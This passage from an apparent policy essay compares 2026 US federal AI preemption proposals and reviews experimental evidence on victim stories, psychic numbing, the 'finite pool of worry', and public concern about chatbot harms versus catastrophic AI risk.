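Two plans published in November would go further. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety plans and incident reports, fine companies for violations and let the government stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. The announcement from Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), quotes her calling the act "a floor – not a ceiling," so states could pass stronger laws. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes official hazard levels for AI, like those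 for dangerous germs, and independent examiners inside the companies. It argues directly for protecting statistical victims: "We can't wait until Americans are harmed to act."

The main federal proposals differ in what they would do to state laws and what they offer in return:

| Proposal | State laws on frontier AI | State chatbot laws for children | What Congress would pass in return |
|---|---|---|---|
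| Moratorium, 2025 | Blocked for ten years, later five | At risk | Almost nothing |
| White House offer, June 2026 | Blocked for three years | Unclear | Children's online safety, age verification, protection from digital copies |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Blocked for three years | Some at risk | Safety plans, incident reports, audits |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Overridden | Unclear | Duty to prevent catastrophes, power to block releases |
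| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Stronger laws kept | Stronger laws kept | Safety plans, incident reports, fines, emergency powers |

Only the June offer would have removed frontier AI laws and replaced them only with unrelated protections. The SAFE AI Act shows that a catastrophic-risk bill need not threaten laws protecting children, although its sponsors had not yet published the full text.

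California, meanwhile, was strengthening both kinds of law. About two months after Newsom signed Adam's Law, his administration recommended that the state set mandatory safety standards for advanced AI, according to the Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. The recommendations were not yet law.

Based on this record, chatbot deaths took some committee time away from catastrophic-risk legislation in the summer of 2026 and may have made it easier to win support for preemption. They have not prevented the passage of any catastrophic-risk law that would clearly have passed otherwise. The 1963 test ban solved the visible problem of fallout and gave people a reason to stop worrying about the larger nuclear danger. Congress has not yet solved the problem of chatbot harm to children in a way that could similarly reduce concern about catastrophic AI risk. The GUARD Act,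 the Kids Online Safety Act and the FRONTIER Act will expire if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends on January 3, 2027.

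## Experiments on victims, large numbers and competing worries

People who believe that victim campaigns distort policy often turn to psychology, because the congressional record shows which bills moved and when, but not what legislators or voters were thinking. They make three claims whose experimental support is weaker than their popularity suggests: that one named victim moves people more than any statistic, that concern fades as the number of victims grows, and that worrying about one danger makes people worry less about others. Most of the evidence comes from studies of people who do not write laws.

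### One girl or three million children

The most famous test of Schelling's idea about identified victims took place at a university in Pennsylvania. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid 121 people $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to the charity Save the Children. Some letters had a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others had statistics, such as food shortages affecting more than three million children in Malawi. Among people who read only the letter, those shown Rokia gave an average of $2.83 and those shown the statistics gave an average of $1.17.

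Half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. They gave $1.36 for Rokia and $1.26 in response to the statistics. The lesson made people respond to the two appeals about equally, but only because it halved the gifts for Rokia.

In another experiment, with 159 people, Rokia's story alone raised $2.38 and the statistics alone raised $1.14. A letter with both raised only $1.43. Victims' campaigns usually present a story together with a tally, so this result suggests the tally could weaken the story.

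Each group in these experiments had only a few dozen people, and later researchers have struggled to find such a large difference. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Lee and Feeley pooled 41 comparisons and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and people's willingness to help. In the Rokia experiment, where the standard deviation of gifts was about $2, a correlation of 0.05 would mean a difference of about 20 cents instead of $1.66.

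The average also combines appeals that identified a single person, where the correlation was 0.10, with appeals that identified a group, where it was −0.09. The negative correlation means people were slightly less willing to help when a group was identified, but it comes from only eight comparisons and could be due to chance. The difference matters for victim tallies because a memorial with 50 photographs is more like a group appeal than like the appeal about Rokia.

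Even 0.05 may be too high. The three largest studies in the meta-analysis found almost no effect, including one with 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004. Maier and colleagues reanalyzed the same data, found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published, and estimated the average at 0.002. However, Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* warns that their statistical method can pull estimates toward zero, so a result near zero does not prove the effect is absent.

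Maier and colleagues also repeated the Rokia experiment. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a register of replications, lists the replication as failed. Identifying the victim explained essentially none of the variation in giving (at most about 0.3 percent). A separate team repeated a similar experiment, originally by Kogut and Ritov, with 1,835 Americans, who were no more generous to a named sick child than to an unnamed one. Both replications asked about hypothetical donations, so they don't rule out an effect on real ones.

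A name and a photograph probably add little by themselves, but real campaigns offer much more. In 1987 people sent more than $700,000 for "Baby Jessica," a toddler who had fallen into a well in Texas, but she also had two days of national news coverage, far more exposure than a letter could provide.

The Rokia experiments are also relevant to displacement. Discouraging sympathy for one girl did not increase giving to millions of others. Small and colleagues suggest that focusing on individuals may distort how charities spend money but still raise more than any other appeal. Similarly, if legislators paid less attention to bereaved parents, they might not spend the freed time on catastrophic risk. But the experiments can't establish this, because each person saw only one appeal and never had to choose between Rokia and the others.

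### When the numbers grow

In *If I look at the mass I will never act*, Slovic asks why people who make extraordinary efforts to rescue one person repeatedly ignore genocide. Part of his answer is "psychic numbing," in which feeling is strongest for a single victim, weakens when there are two, and collapses when the victims become a statistic.

A meta-analysis, *Helping one or helping many?*, combined 41 studies with 13,259 participants and found that larger groups of victims tended to receive less help. The replication with 1,835 Americans found no such drop, as participants offered about as much for eight sick children as for one. That is still a kind of numbness, since they offered about an eighth as much per child when there were eight.

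Either result suggests that warning people AI could kill millions may be no more persuasive than warning of fewer deaths. But these studies asked people to help strangers, usually children who were already sick or hungry, whereas an AI catastrophe might also kill the person hearing the warning and their family. Large numbers may not weaken fear for oneself the way they weaken sympathy. In 1959 most Americans named war as the country's most urgent problem, though a nuclear war would have had more victims than anyone could picture.

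### Stories and votes

Giving away a few dollars is also very different from supporting a law. Petrova (2026), in *The psychological power of naming legislation after victims*, describes three experiments that came closer to the second decision. The psychologist Krystia Reed and colleagues asked people to vote on bills, with or without a victim's story:

- **Solitary confinement.** The researchers showed 112 students a bill to restrict solitary confinement for young people in detention. Every student who read about a teenager who had died after six weeks in solitary voted for it, compared with about three-quarters of those who read only the legal text.
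- **Drunk driving.** Another 194 adults considered a bill requiring alcohol and drug monitors for people on parole. Support was nearly 80 percent among those who read about a teenager killed by an intoxicated driver and about 60 percent among the rest.
- **Name or story.** With 365 students, the researchers tested a victim's name and story separately. The story substantially increased support. The name alone made no significant difference.

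If this applies to real legislation, calling SB 1119 "Adam's Law" helped the bill less than the Raines' account of what happened to their son did.

The story helped partly by explaining the bill. Some students who had not read the story voted no because they thought the bill promoted solitary confinement. The experiments compared a story with no story, so they don't show that a story persuades people more than good statistics would. All of the bills were fairly popular anyway, and nobody in the experiments bore the consequences of a bad law.

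### What legislators do with a story

A few researchers have experimented on officials themselves. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes one of the larger studies, which was about AI. In late 2021, the researchers emailed about 7,300 state legislators an invitation to a webinar. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information, and a control group received only background on the organization that sent the email.

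The researchers recorded who clicked on a link, registered or attended. Their journal article, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, reports that stories increased engagement by 34 percent and expert information by 28 percent, too small a difference to show that stories work better. These increases are relative, so if 6 in 100 legislators would have responded to the control email, a 34 percent increase would bring the number to about 8.

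Some of the stories had no victim and described competition between the United States and China. Legislators responded about equally to economic and ethical themes, which suggests that a story can get their attention without a victim. People who warn about catastrophic risk could tell such stories too. But the experiment took place a year before the release of ChatGPT, when few legislators had a settled view of AI, and clicks are weak evidence of how legislators would vote.

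A story's effect on policymakers may depend on who tells it. Brennen (2025), in *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention*, reports on five randomized trials at Penn State, each with between 5,946 and 11,212 emails to federal and state policymakers about substance use. Recipients clicked on a fact sheet more often when senders described their own experience or their reasons for studying the subject. Telling somebody else's story did not help and sometimes reduced engagement. Elizabeth Long, who led the research, suggests that policymakers may find such stories inauthentic. Garcia and Raine told Congress about their own sons, and a lobbyist who retold their stories might have had less success.

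Other experiments found that stories did nothing or backfired:

- Bochon, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Nudging policymakers on gendered impacts of policy*, invited 263 officials and advisers in Canada's Northwest Territories to a ten-minute briefing. Ten of the 130 who received a plain invitation attended, but only four of the 133 whose invitation included two women's stories. The difference could easily be chance.
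- In *Effectively communicating with local policymakers*, researchers gave 331 local officials one of four briefs about using zoning rules to reduce obesity. About 59 percent of those who read the usual brief agreed that it gave a strong reason to act, compared with 32 percent of those who read one built around a story.
- Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, tested messages about childcare on state legislators in late 2019. They had expected stories to increase support for public spending, but found that stories could reduce it.

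Legislative staff may also react differently from the legislators they work for. The review *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers* describes a study in which staff preferred to use and share briefs built around stories, while legislators preferred data.

The topics of the stories could explain some of these failures. Bochon and colleagues mention research suggesting that a personal story can draw attention away from the wider causes of a problem. Obesity and expensive childcare have many causes, and a story about one family does not make it obvious what the government should do. The response is more obvious in a story about a chatbot that encouraged a child to harm himself, because there is a product to regulate and a company to blame.

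None of these experiments put a bereaved parent in front of a senator. An official can ignore an email unnoticed, but a senator at a televised hearing knows that voters, reporters and the family are watching. That pressure could change a vote even if the story did not persuade the senator. The best evidence for this effect still comes from politicians' own accounts, such as Durbin's remark that families had brought the problem close to home.

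### The finite pool of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber suggested that people have a "finite pool of worry," so that worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. If she is right, news about deaths linked to chatbots could reduce concern about catastrophic AI risk, even if nobody intends it to.

The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers an unusual chance to test this idea, because almost everyone suddenly had a new worry. If the pool of worry is finite, concern about climate change should have fallen. Some small, early studies suggested that it had, according to the British Psychological Society.

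Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) had better data because they surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had declined. Even after the first lockdown, participants saw it as a bigger threat than COVID-19.

Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, got a different result from tweets about climate change posted from 2019 through 2021. As COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, the tweets became less negative and expressed less fear and anger, according to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022). Smirnov and Hsieh took this as support for Weber's idea. But tweets show what people choose to discuss in public, and the most worried people may have been tweeting about the pandemic instead.

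*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), which Weber helped write, may reconcile these results. It measured worry and attention separately and found that during the pandemic people paid less attention to climate change and terrorism but did not become less worried about them. The later journal article, *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry and finite pool*, distinguishes a finite pool of attention from a finite pool of worry and notes that there had been no conclusive evidence for the latter.

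The distinction matters because agenda setting concerns attention. A person can stay just as afraid of a danger while reading less about it, discussing it less with friends and never mentioning it to a member of Congress.

The two AI risks are also more closely related than a virus and the climate. Some of the same companies are involved in both, and a parent who learns that a company released a dangerous chatbot might trust that company less to control a more powerful system. Concern about one risk could then spread to the other, as seems to have happened with fallout and nuclear war in the 1950s.

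### Experiments on the two kinds of AI risk

In most arguments about distraction in AI, critics make the opposite claim, that talk of human extinction diverts attention from harms AI is already causing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out and disputes one form of this argument, that such talk feeds hype and investment. The paper's simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the resulting rush to build AI made people more concerned about extinction.

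Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the critics' claim in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, some of whom read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. The headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this is evidence against the idea that such headlines distract individuals, but that it does not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

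Although stories about catastrophe do not reduce concern about immediate harms, a story about a dead teenager might still reduce concern about catastrophic risk. Hoes and Gilardi's participants were already much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. People may hold on to a strong concern about something they have seen or read about for years, but give up a weaker one about something that has never happened.

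No published experiment appears to have tested whether reading about a chatbot death changes how much people worry about catastrophic AI risk, or the reverse. Researchers could easily do so by randomly assigning people to read about a chatbot death, a catastrophic risk, both or something unrelated, then asking about both dangers. They would need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a small effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. That is about 6,300 people in total, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

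The wording of the questions would matter as much as the number of people. People who rate each danger separately can say they are "very worried" about both, so a poll of this kind may find no competition even when they would put one far ahead of the other. Asking which danger Congress should deal with first makes them choose. The polls that showed concern about nuclear war collapsing by 1965 asked for the most urgent problem, so they measured priority.

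### Two worries and one committee session

Congress works more like the question that forces a choice. Suppose 80 percent of voters are very worried about both AI risks, and a narrow majority, 55 percent, would deal with chatbots and children first. If a committee chairman has time for only one bill before the recess and follows the majority, he will spend the whole session on the children's bill, and the other bill will wait. A small change in voters' priorities, perhaps too small for most experiments to detect, could decide which bill goes first.

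Although voters can worry about one danger without worrying less about another, negotiators often have to give up one provision to get another. A senator equally worried about both dangers could still have accepted the White House's June 2026 offer to trade state AI laws for children's online safety if it seemed the best deal available.

Neither limit is fixed. A chairman can schedule another session, and negotiators can put both subjects in one bill. They are more likely to do so if someone presses them, and public worry does not automatically create that pressure. *Is technology governance changing* (2024), a study of what leads American policymakers to pay attention to AI, found that public discussion influenced them only when it was about the economy, and not when it was about AI's ethical implications. Congress could therefore turn to other subjects even if people remained just as worried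 about an AI catastrophe.
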